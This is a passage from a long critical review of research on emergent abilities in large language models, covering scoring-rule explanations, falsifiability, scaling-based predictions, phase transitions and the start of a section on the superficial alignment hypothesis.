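*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A common rule, *exact match*, gives a point only if the whole answer is right. A ten-token answer is then like a task with ten steps that must all succeed. If each token is independently right with probability p, the answer earns the point with probability p^10. A more lenient rule counts the wrong tokens, and that count averages 10(1 − p).

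| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model's errors fall from five to two between the first and second rows, but its exact-match score hardly changes. The score then rises from 11 to 60 per cent between the second and fourth rows, although errors fall by only another one and a half.

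Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the chance of getting a token right is p = e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all ten right is e^(−10ℓ). Suppose that every tenfold increase in size halves the loss, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The exact-match score then rises from about one in nine million to one in 3,000, 2 per cent, 14 per cent and 37 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero, so a researcher would see no progress between them and then a climb.

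Yet nothing sudden happened inside these models, and the climb is predictable because the negative logarithm of the score is 10ℓ, which also halves at every step. Someone who measured the second and third scores precisely enough could work out the fourth and fifth. But measuring a score of one in 3,000 takes many thousands of questions, and benchmarks often have only a few hundred.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, though Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues use the calculation as an approximation, so its usefulness depends on how well it matches real models.

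Wei and colleagues had seen part of this in 2022, when they warned that exact-match scoring could make a series of small improvements look like emergence. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get every part of a long answer right.

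### Three attempts to make the jumps disappear, or appear

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They began by asking the four GPT-3 models then available to the public to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. If the explanation was right, scoring with partial credit would turn the jump into a gradual rise. It did when they rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. They also predicted that even the smallest models would beat chance if the test was long enough to detect it, and after they generated more questions, all of them did. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies.

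These were good predictions because we would expect different results if the leap in skill were real. If small models couldn't add, testing them on more questions would have confirmed that they score at chance. The evidence for a gradual rise is weaker because it comes from only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase, and the results can't rule out a leap within it.

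Berti and colleagues also doubt that counting wrong tokens measures skill at arithmetic. In their example, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong, although the correct answer is 9724 and the model is out by 7,000. This is a fair question about construct validity, but exact match has the opposite fault, because it treats 2724 and a random word as equally wrong. They also object that the plots with extra questions use a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10 to almost 100 per cent look gentle. They are right that the rise is large, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose that scale to show whether the tiny scores of small models lie on the predicted curve, and a steep rise can be predictable. Berti and colleagues have a stronger point when they say that the formula and the data were compared only by eye, with no statistical test.

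In their second analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues found jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent appeared under just two rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The 92 per cent would mean less if most tasks used those two rules anyway, but Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and the jumps don't appear under the others. LaMDA had also shown jumps on some tasks under the multiple-choice rule. These disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the tasks with the *Brier score*, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the right option.

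To find candidates automatically, they used a formula from BIG-Bench's creators that divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring models. According to Berti and colleagues, they counted a result above 100 as emergence. Berti and colleagues suggest that 20 or more might qualify, and give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. This is below even their suggested threshold, but they still regard the rise as a discontinuous jump. Three years after the first paper, researchers evidently had no agreed rule for how steep a sudden rise must be.

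BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, though their figures multiply to 88,000. Either number is large enough that a few curves are likely to show sudden jumps by chance.

In their third analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. Some small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks suddenly seemed to acquire an ability. Other networks learnt to classify handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but when they had to get several characters right in a row to score a point, the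 curve looked like the published examples of emergence.

The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that one caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They say only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and deny claiming that language models cannot have such abilities.

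### What users want, and what loss reveals

Wei replied that exact match is often the right way to score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does not help test whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding that credit would be arbitrary.

This is persuasive as a point about usefulness. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a company deciding whether to sell a coding tool needs to know how often its programs run. But Wei defends the importance of the jump without settling its cause. A model can become useful quite suddenly because it has slowly reduced its errors, as the table shows. Anyone studying how models learn should look at that slow reduction, even though deciding what a model can be trusted with requires the exact score.

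Wei also argued that a smooth substitute score is really valuable only if it helps predict the abrupt one, and he had then seen no substantial evidence that it did. He added that some jumps remain even with smoother scores. For example, when models transliterate words from the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve bends sharply as model size increases, and other scores that give partial credit rise sharply at the same size.

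Berti and colleagues repeat this example and add others, including translation from French to English. The translation result is less convincing than they suggest, because it relies on BLEU, which scores a translation by the short sequences of words it shares with a reference text. They treat BLEU as continuous, but Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that it is not. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no sequence of four words. The kink in transliteration loss is better evidence, since loss has no such thresholds.

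Schaeffer's explanation works less well for multiple-choice tests than for arithmetic. On a single question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right answer from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no points to one. But a benchmark contains hundreds of questions, and if models cross 0.5 on different questions at different sizes, the average score rises gradually. The average jumps only if models cross 0.5 on many questions at about the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

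Du and colleagues examined this more closely in experiments that Berti and colleagues describe. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and used twelve tasks to test copies saved throughout training. On four of the tasks, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the pre-training loss fell to a certain level, and then improved abruptly. This level was similar for all three models. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the jump remained when they used two continuous scores, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. This contradicts the idea that continuous scores always remove the jumps, although the models covered a fairly narrow range of sizes.

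Du and colleagues concluded that emergence depends more on loss than on size, and they proposed a new definition. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes it, an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Loss is a better variable than size because it reflects the quality of the data and the length of training. But like the earlier definition, this one fits every ability that models acquire in training, because a model that has not started training has a very high loss and no abilities. The definition also leaves out the finding about thresholds, which is informative.

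### Whether anything could refute the account

Some critics think the account has a deeper fault than bad scoring. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that people use "scaling hypothesis" for two claims. The *weak scaling hypothesis* is that a model's loss on new data falls as a power law in the computation used to train it. The *strong scaling hypothesis* is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

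The weak hypothesis is easy to falsify, because it would be false if loss stopped falling as computation grew, or followed a curve other than a power law. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only if lower loss brings greater ability. Many researchers believe it does, because a network can't predict unfamiliar text well by memorising and so has to learn a compact model of whatever produced the text. That is a separate theory, which even a perfect power law for loss wouldn't prove.

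The strong hypothesis is the one people find exciting, so Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask what "emergent" adds to it. They find the 2022 definition far too broad because it would make every human mental ability emergent. Language, for example, would count because children can't speak at birth but can a few years later. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin instead adopt the narrower definition of Schaeffer and colleagues, which requires an ability to appear both sharply and unpredictably.

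Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the hypothesis fails if unpredictability is part of the claim, because its supporters then can't say which ability will appear or at what size. They can count any ability a larger model gains as a success, but if it gains none, they have made no prediction for that result to contradict. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that tests made for humans may not measure the same things in machines, so it can be unclear whether an ability has appeared. They want researchers to name the expected abilities in advance, register the predictions, and use several kinds of score.

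Their argument works against the open-ended claim that "larger models will have new abilities that nobody expects". Failed attempts cannot refute this claim, just as they cannot refute "models can do X". Wei and colleagues came closer to a testable prediction. They listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still performed at chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. But they did not say how many of the tasks would improve, or at what scale. They could have predicted, for example, that a model trained with ten times the computation would perform well above chance on at least ten of the tasks. A result of nine or fewer would then have counted against them.

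But the argument doesn't work against a claim about a particular ability. One good prediction would refute the claim that "nobody can predict from smaller models when multiplication will appear". The claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable can therefore be refuted, unless supporters respond to a successful prediction by saying that the ability wasn't emergent after all. That response would make the claim a tautology, since only abilities that nobody had predicted would still count as emergent. To prevent this, researchers can agree on a list of emergent abilities before trying to predict them.

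### Predicting abilities that were supposed to be unpredictable

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tried this with four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Hashimoto also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

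Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. These scores were so closely related that three weighted combinations of them captured about 97 per cent of the variation. For each emergent task, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's accuracy from these three numbers. They used only weaker models to fit the curve, then checked its predictions for stronger ones. For the two language tasks, they fitted it to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. For arithmetic, they had to lower the limit to a quarter of that because too many models under the original limit were already nearly perfect.

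The predictions were accurate, even though many of the models used to make them did poorly on the tasks. Including so many models also showed that the leaps were steep but smooth curves. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them against later models. In September they found that the curves still worked for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, then among the most capable models available for download.

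This is strong evidence that performance on those four tasks is predictable, and outsiders can check the dates. But to predict how well a new model multiplies, Ruan and colleagues needed its scores on other benchmarks, which exist only after someone has trained it. Predictions from training computation alone were much worse, probably because model families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation. Within one family, the general scores rise steadily with computation, so a developer could predict those scores first and use them to predict multiplication, but errors in the first prediction would carry over into the second. The 2022 claim therefore holds up quite well if read literally, as a claim about extending a curve plotted against computation across different families.

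Ruan and colleagues also knew which abilities to look for. They showed that one can find where a known ability rises, but this would not have helped anyone in 2019 think of testing for that ability.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses the results of fine-tuning weaker models on a task to estimate when stronger models will manage the task without fine-tuning. On MMLU and GSM8K, this method could predict the point of emergence from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation. On two language tests, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, it needed models trained with roughly half. Wei had written that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the computation, whereas developers had predicted GPT-4's loss from models with less than a thousandth. The method narrows this gap, but each new generation may use ten times as much computation as the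 last, so models from one generation may be too small to predict an ability that emerges in the next.

### What each side can still claim

Schaeffer and colleagues have established that a sudden jump in exact-match scores is not by itself evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Anyone who reports such a jump now needs to show that it remains under a continuous score and with enough test questions. Their explanation is the best available for arithmetic, but they have not shown, or claimed, that it covers every reported jump.

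Wei and colleagues can still claim that scores people care about may stay near chance for a long time as models grow, then climb quickly. A few jumps, such as the one in transliteration, also remain when the scoring changes. But they can no longer make the general claim that small models show no sign of a coming jump, because there often are signs, though finding them may take unusual measurements.

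Newer studies support parts of both positions. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two large collections of public models, with 1,186 and 4,569 entries. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. Scores changed gradually with size, and on some of the harder tests they fell again in the largest models. This is useful evidence against sudden leaps as a general rule, but a curve drawn through thousands of models could easily hide jumps that happened at different sizes in different model families. Other recent experiments repeated training many times or varied the data, and found abrupt changes that remained when performance was measured with continuous scores.

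Lu and colleagues raise a different objection. They tested four model families on 22 tasks, and without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. They concluded that the supposed abilities are "not truly emergent" and result from learning from examples in the prompt, together with memory and knowledge of language. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* includes this among the arguments that the abilities are illusory. But a skill built from these components could still appear suddenly as models grow. Berti and colleagues answer that newer models score far higher, though it is hard to tell from a high score how a model achieved it.

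Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reject the terms of the dispute, arguing that test scores alone can't show whether a skill is emergent, however suddenly or gradually they rise. They use the word as scientists who study complex systems do, for cases in which a system reorganises itself so that a much simpler description predicts its behaviour. For instance, one can predict the flow of water without tracking its molecules. To show that addition is emergent in this sense, researchers would have to find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains how it adds, without following every parameter.

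Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and also ask whether interfering with the mechanism changes the behaviour. It is much stricter than the 2022 definition. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but nobody has yet checked most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

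## Phase transitions: what the physics term requires and what has been measured

Wei and colleagues called the jumps in their test scores phase transitions, but physicists mean something more specific by the term. A *phase* is a stable condition of a large system, such as liquid water or steam. A *control parameter* is a quantity whose change can move the system from one phase to another, usually temperature or pressure. An *order parameter* is a measurement that distinguishes the phases. For water boiling at sea level, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter can be density, which falls by a factor of about 1,600 at 100 °C.

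Boiling is a *first-order*, or discontinuous, transition because the density jumps. In magnetised iron, the magnetisation weakens as the iron gets hotter and reaches zero at about 770 °C without a jump. This is a *continuous*, or second-order, transition, and the temperature at which it happens is a *critical point*. The graph of magnetisation against temperature still has a sharp corner there.

### What the theory adds to the word

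The physicist Lev Landau described both kinds of transition with a simple function, which Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, apply to a small neural network. In its simplest form, the function is

S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴

where m is the order parameter, u is a positive constant and r depends on the control parameter. For iron, r is positive above the critical temperature and negative below it. The system settles wherever S is lowest, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. The slope of S is m(r + um²), which is zero at m = 0. If r is positive, that is the only valley. If r is negative, m = 0 becomes the top of a hill with a valley on each side, at plus and minus √(−r/u), and the system ends up in one of them. With u = 1, the size of the order parameter is:

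| r | Order parameter |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.1 |
| −0.04 | 0.2 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 |

The order parameter rises from zero without a jump, but very steeply at first, and it doubles when the distance past the critical point quadruples. Someone who measured 0.1 at r = −0.01 could predict 0.2 at r = −0.04, and a measurement of 0.4 would show that the prediction was wrong. That prediction is much riskier than "there will be a sudden change".

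The theory also predicts warning signs. As r falls towards zero, the valley at m = 0 gets flatter, so random disturbances push the system further from the bottom. The variance of m is roughly 1/(Λr), where Λ grows with the size of the system. If Λ is 10,000, the typical fluctuation is 0.01 at r = 1, 0.02 at r = 0.25 and 0.05 at r = 0.04. An observer could notice this growth while the average of m was still zero.

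A first-order transition need not give such a warning. Lavie and colleagues illustrate it with a function that has an extra term:

S(m) = (r/2)m² − (w/4)m⁴ + (v/6)m⁶

When w and v both equal 1, a second valley forms away from zero once r falls below 0.25. It becomes as deep as the one at zero when r = 3/16, or about 0.19, and the order parameter then jumps from 0 to about 0.87. The valley at zero has hardly flattened by this point, so with Λ at 10,000, the typical fluctuation just before the jump is only about 0.02.

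Only an infinitely large system has a perfectly sharp transition. In a finite system, fluctuations round off the corner or the jump. In the first example with r = 0, m is 0 in an infinite system, but in a finite system it is typically about 0.26 when Λ is 100, 0.08 when Λ is 10,000 and 0.03 when Λ is a million. A glass of water contains about 10^25 molecules, so the rounding is too small to notice.

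A steep curve measured in a system of one size could therefore be a rounded transition or a *crossover*, which is a fast change with no discontinuity behind it. Physicists tell the two apart by measuring systems of several sizes. If the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows, it is probably a real transition. If it stays smooth, it is a crossover.

### Three claims under one name

AI researchers use "phase transition" for at least three different claims. They may mean that a model's behaviour changes abruptly during one training run, that an ability appears only in models above a certain size, or that a mechanism inside the network changes abruptly. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. In grokking, for example, test scores jump during training while the mechanism responsible for them grows gradually.

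*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that jumps in benchmark scores as models get larger are like physical phase transitions. It is unclear whether abilities have distinct phases at all, since some jumps become gradual under other scoring rules. The control parameter also differs, because temperature is a single number, while "scale" stands for a huge collection of related texts, millions of parameters that affect one another during training, or both. The paper also argues that scores alone can't show a reorganisation. The same is true of ordinary software, where a program may fail every test until someone adds the last missing instruction, and then pass them all, without any change of phase.

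Krakauer and colleagues point out that water molecules are all alike and form ice without being trained. In a language model, training adjusts every parameter individually, and the data supply most of the structure. The researchers don't think this rules out emergence in trained systems, but they want evidence from inside the network, such as an unpublished result by Guth and Ménard in which the statistical pattern of a network's weights changed qualitatively at the point where its error peaked.

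The objection to "scale" is serious for plots that compare different companies' models, because data, design and size all vary at once. It is less serious for a controlled experiment, in which researchers can vary one quantity and hold the others fixed. Physicists also have to do this when they measure the boiling point of water, which depends on pressure. The demand for evidence from inside the network is harder to meet, and most published curves of benchmark scores don't meet it.

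### A change during one training run

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter network, with the same general design as large language models, on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They trained it five times from different random starting points, had it generate text at intervals over 600 steps, and counted a generated word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

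Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words rose sharply, from about 1.5 letters towards 2.5. The number of different misspellings peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. The loss curve showed nothing unusual. Because several measures changed together, Hong and Hong conclude that the model went through a reorganisation like a phase transition.

Hong and Hong's main order parameter is less informative than it looks. They divided the text into groups of 21 words, counted the correct words in each group, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for rare, independent events, and they interpret a lower value as hidden regularity. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and ended below it, while the ratio for incorrect words started below 1 and ended near it.

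But a model could produce this pattern just by getting more words right. If each of the 21 words is independently correct with probability p, the number of correct words has variance 21p(1 − p) and mean 21p, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8, although the words are still independent. Hong and Hong's other main statistic measures how far the counts depart from the pattern of rare, independent events, so it also changes automatically as p rises. Agreement between these measures is therefore weak evidence of a deeper reorganisation.

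They also interpret the temporary increase in misspellings as a sign of a first-order transition, in which a system must cross a barrier between two valleys. A simpler explanation is that longer words can be misspelt in more ways. There are 26 possible strings of one letter, 676 of two and 17,576 of three, so a model that gradually moved on to longer words would produce a greater variety of errors until it learnt to spell them.

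In all five runs of the experiment, word formation improved quickly while the loss curve showed no obvious change. Every run used the same size of network, so the experiment can't show whether the change would be sharper in a larger one. Hong and Hong leave that test to future work. They also studied only one dataset and one design, so it is too early to apply the result to the training of large models.

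### A change in an internal mechanism

Lavie and colleagues studied a much simpler task and made much more exact predictions. *Attention* lets a language model draw information from other positions in the text and give each position its own weight. A *copy head* is a part of the network that gives nearly all the weight to the previous token. It forms the first half of an *induction head*, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Researchers have found that induction heads are important for learning from examples in a prompt.

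The team trained a network with a single attention layer on sequences of random tokens. At each position, the network had to output the previous token. The control parameter was the number of training sequences. The order parameters were the strengths of two attention patterns, one that spreads attention evenly over the whole sequence and one that copies the previous token. The team made assumptions about the network and its training, and derived from them a function that plays the role of S. One part of the function favours simple patterns with small weights, while the other favours patterns that predict the training answers. More data strengthens the second part until the copying pattern dominates.

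They then trained networks on different amounts of data and compared the results with the theory. With standard *softmax* attention, whose weights are positive and add up to 1, the theory predicts a first-order transition. The function has two valleys, and the one for copying becomes deeper than the other at about 300 training sequences. In the trained networks, the copy pattern's strength jumped and the loss dropped abruptly at about that point.

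With *linear* attention, a simplified version without that constraint on the weights, the changes were more gradual. The network first went through a continuous transition from ignoring the context to attending to all of it equally. Lavie and colleagues put that transition at about 23 sequences when discussing the theory and about 100 when describing the experiments. The copy pattern then grew through a smooth crossover, which the theory places at around 320 sequences. For linear attention, they reported only the runs that reached the best solution, so those results may look tidier than typical training would.

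This is far better evidence than a steep curve, because the theory predicted both the kind of transition and roughly where it would occur, and the prediction could have failed. Lavie and colleagues also varied the sequence length and the number of different tokens, and the boundary moved as their formula implied. According to the formula's leading term, the threshold for softmax attention grows as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 tokens to 100 should multiply it by about eight. The jump appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't have caused it.

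Someone monitoring the network with linear attention would see partial progress before a new ability arrived, while someone monitoring the softmax network would not. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying under softmax is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". This is too strong, because their own formula predicts the onset from the length of the sequences, the number of tokens and the training settings. A good enough theory could therefore make up for the lack of warning in the network's behaviour.

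The result is also narrower than the phrase "phase transition" suggests. Each point on the curve is a separately trained network, and the theory describes the solution that the data favour for a given number of sequences. The result doesn't show that the change is abrupt during a single training run, or that it depends on the number of parameters. The network has at least one layer too few for a full induction head, and its training sequences are random tokens, unlike real text. Nobody has derived a comparable prediction for an ability such as arithmetic in a large language model.

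### A change across model sizes

Most plots of ability against model size show one training run for each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size. Runs at the same size differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

One task was to add 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 runs for each model size. At many sizes, most runs did either well or badly, with few in between. On a similar counting task with 250 runs per size, the researchers could pick one seed whose scores jumped as the models grew and another whose scores rose in nearly a straight line, and a reader who saw only one of these plots would have attributed its shape to model size.

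Suppose, for example, that a failed run always scores 5 per cent and a successful one 95 per cent, and that the chance of success at six increasing sizes is 10, 30, 45, 55, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score rises fairly steadily, from 14 to 32, 45.5, 54.5, 68 and 86 per cent. But the most common score jumps from 5 to 95 per cent between the third size and the fourth, and someone who trained only one model per size could see a jump almost anywhere, or several jumps up and down.

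In the real results too, the average score and the proportion of successful runs were changing only gradually when the most common score on the addition task jumped. But a distinct group of successful runs did appear suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and no single-layer model could handle the longer numbers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the skill requires. This threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, which is where an ordinary scaling plot would suggest that the ability emerges.

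The two groups also appeared when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with the highest loss on any token of the answer. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that some jumps remain under continuous scores. The split also counts against the idea that models gain an ability at a fixed size, because two models of the same size, trained on the same data, could differ completely.

To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued the training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the data were MMLU questions, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, one scoring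 near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. Above 20 per cent, all copies scored at about the guessing level or higher. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10 per cent.

Most of this change consisted of learning to answer in the right format, since a model has to answer with one of the four options even to guess. The 80 copies also shared almost all their earlier training, so they took less compute than 80 separately trained models but are only a substitute for them. The experiment makes it plausible that luck affects jumps in larger models, but it doesn't show how much luck contributed to the jumps that Wei and colleagues plotted.

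Two groups of runs resemble the two valleys of a first-order transition. A physicist would test the resemblance by varying the control parameter in systems of several sizes and checking whether the range in which both groups are common narrows as the systems grow. This is awkward when the claim is about model size, because size would have to be both the control parameter and the size of the system. A claim with another control parameter, such as the share of MMLU questions in the training data, would be easier to test. Researchers could vary that share in models of perhaps five or six sizes, since two are too few.

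Jumps are only one way abilities can fail to follow a neat curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed 46 tasks on which another team had tested a series of models, and compared the scores with the models' loss on text kept out of training. The scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent).

Lourie and colleagues sort these 28 cases into five patterns, and only one, which they call breakthrough scaling, looks like a sudden improvement. In the other four, models with lower loss did worse, or the scores changed direction, were too noisy to fit or showed no trend. The total of 28 is therefore evidence that abilities are often hard to predict from loss, but it is not a count of phase transitions.

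The pattern for a given task also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean curve in another's. The teams used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, and a trend appeared over a wider range. Anyone who claims to have found a transition on a benchmark should therefore repeat the test with another prompt format and another series of models, since a real change in the models should still appear when the number of answer options changes.

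### An audit of one quantified claim

A claim with numbers can still be hard to test. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares 63 models from 16 families on two benchmarks. In HellaSwag, which Amin uses to measure reasoning, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. TruthfulQA, the measure of truthfulness, consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Amin claims that below a critical size, models get less truthful as they get better at reasoning, and that above this size the two improve together.

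The order parameter is called the *coupling*. It is the change in the TruthfulQA score from one model to the next larger one in its family, divided by the change in the HellaSwag score. If HellaSwag rises by 10 points and TruthfulQA falls by 2, the coupling is −0.2. The critical size is the model size at which the coupling crosses zero. Amin puts it at 0.12 billion parameters for the OPT family and 7 billion for Falcon.

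These critical sizes come from the same scores they are supposed to explain. This is accommodation, and the account can accommodate almost anything because each family has its own threshold, and the thresholds vary about 60-fold. Some families, such as Phi and Qwen3, show no change of sign. Amin attributes this to better training data, which would have moved the threshold below the smallest model tested. That may be true, but it means a family without a transition doesn't count against the theory. Falcon has only three models, which give two couplings. If each coupling were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of a negative one followed by a positive one would be one in four.

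The best-studied family, Pythia, has eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Amin estimates its critical size at 3.5 billion, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, so the threshold could be above the size of the largest model. The correlation between the two scores across all eight models is −0.989. The points lie almost on a straight, falling line, so any reversal among the models above 3.5 billion would have to be small.

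One of Amin's two checks from outside this family uses OLMo, a family from another laboratory. OLMo's TruthfulQA score was 31.1 per cent at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, while its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points. The coupling is therefore exactly zero, which Amin calls independent confirmation of the transition. But Amin had used OLMo's own scores to set the predicted boundary. A single zero also can't show a change from negative to positive, and it would also fit the theory that truthfulness in OLMo doesn't depend on size.

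For the other check, Amin fitted equations for how benchmark scores change with model size, then used them to predict the scores of three Llama-2 models left out of the fit. The average error was 5.6 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for the best of the simpler curves, which is evidence that the equations are useful. But the test covered only scores, and only models with at least 7 billion parameters, so it didn't test any prediction of where the coupling would change sign. Amin also acknowledges that the equations work within a phase and fail across transitions.

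Amin fitted the transition to existing results, and neither check predicted a transition in a new family. Amin says that a model's width, training data and design all change the critical size. If so, researchers should be able to calculate the critical size of an unreleased family from these three factors and publish it before anyone runs the benchmarks. If the coupling then changed sign near that size, it would be good evidence for the theory, especially in a family with eight or ten models.

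Even a successful prediction might not show a phase transition. Amin's formula for the coupling is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size, and the critical size is only the point where that line crosses zero. A quantity can cross zero without a phase transition. Under this formula, the truthfulness score would fall more and more slowly, reach a minimum and then gradually start to rise, with no sharp corner in the curve.

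As with the honesty test discussed earlier, it is unclear whether TruthfulQA measures what the title calls "lying", because a model can do worse on it just by learning to repeat more misconceptions.

### Dropping the requirement of a jump

Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" broadly and don't assume that the change is discontinuous. This is reasonable because real networks are finite, so a strict definition would exclude all of them, and physicists themselves recognise continuous transitions. A survey of many experiments also needs a word for fast changes whose exact nature nobody has established.

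As a result, a gradual improvement no longer counts against the claim that a phase transition occurred. If a score climbs from 10 to 80 per cent over a tenfold increase in model size, one reader could call it a phase transition and another could call it ordinary progress, and no further measurement would settle the disagreement.

The broad use of the term also hides differences that affect what people should do. Both networks that Lavie and colleagues trained would count as having a phase transition to copying, although one showed partial progress beforehand and the other did not. A developer who learns only that a dangerous ability "appears in a phase transition" can't tell whether to watch for early signs or assume there will be none. It would be more useful to name the control parameter, the order parameter and the range in which the change should happen, and to say whether the change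 should get sharper in larger systems.

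## The superficial alignment hypothesis: a loose claim given a measurable definition

*Post-training* is everything developers do to a model after pre-training. A pre-trained model only continues text, so if someone asks it how to descale a kettle, it may produce more questions like those on a household forum. After post-training, it will normally explain how to do it. Besides fine-tuning on sample answers, post-training often includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates answers and a program adjusts its parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

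Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, the model has read text in many styles and learns to stick to the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers inferred that if alignment is largely about style, developers should be able to tune a pre-trained model "sufficiently" with a rather small set of examples.

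### A thousand examples

To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with good responses. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on these examples, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58 per cent. The model also did better than the same pre-trained model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

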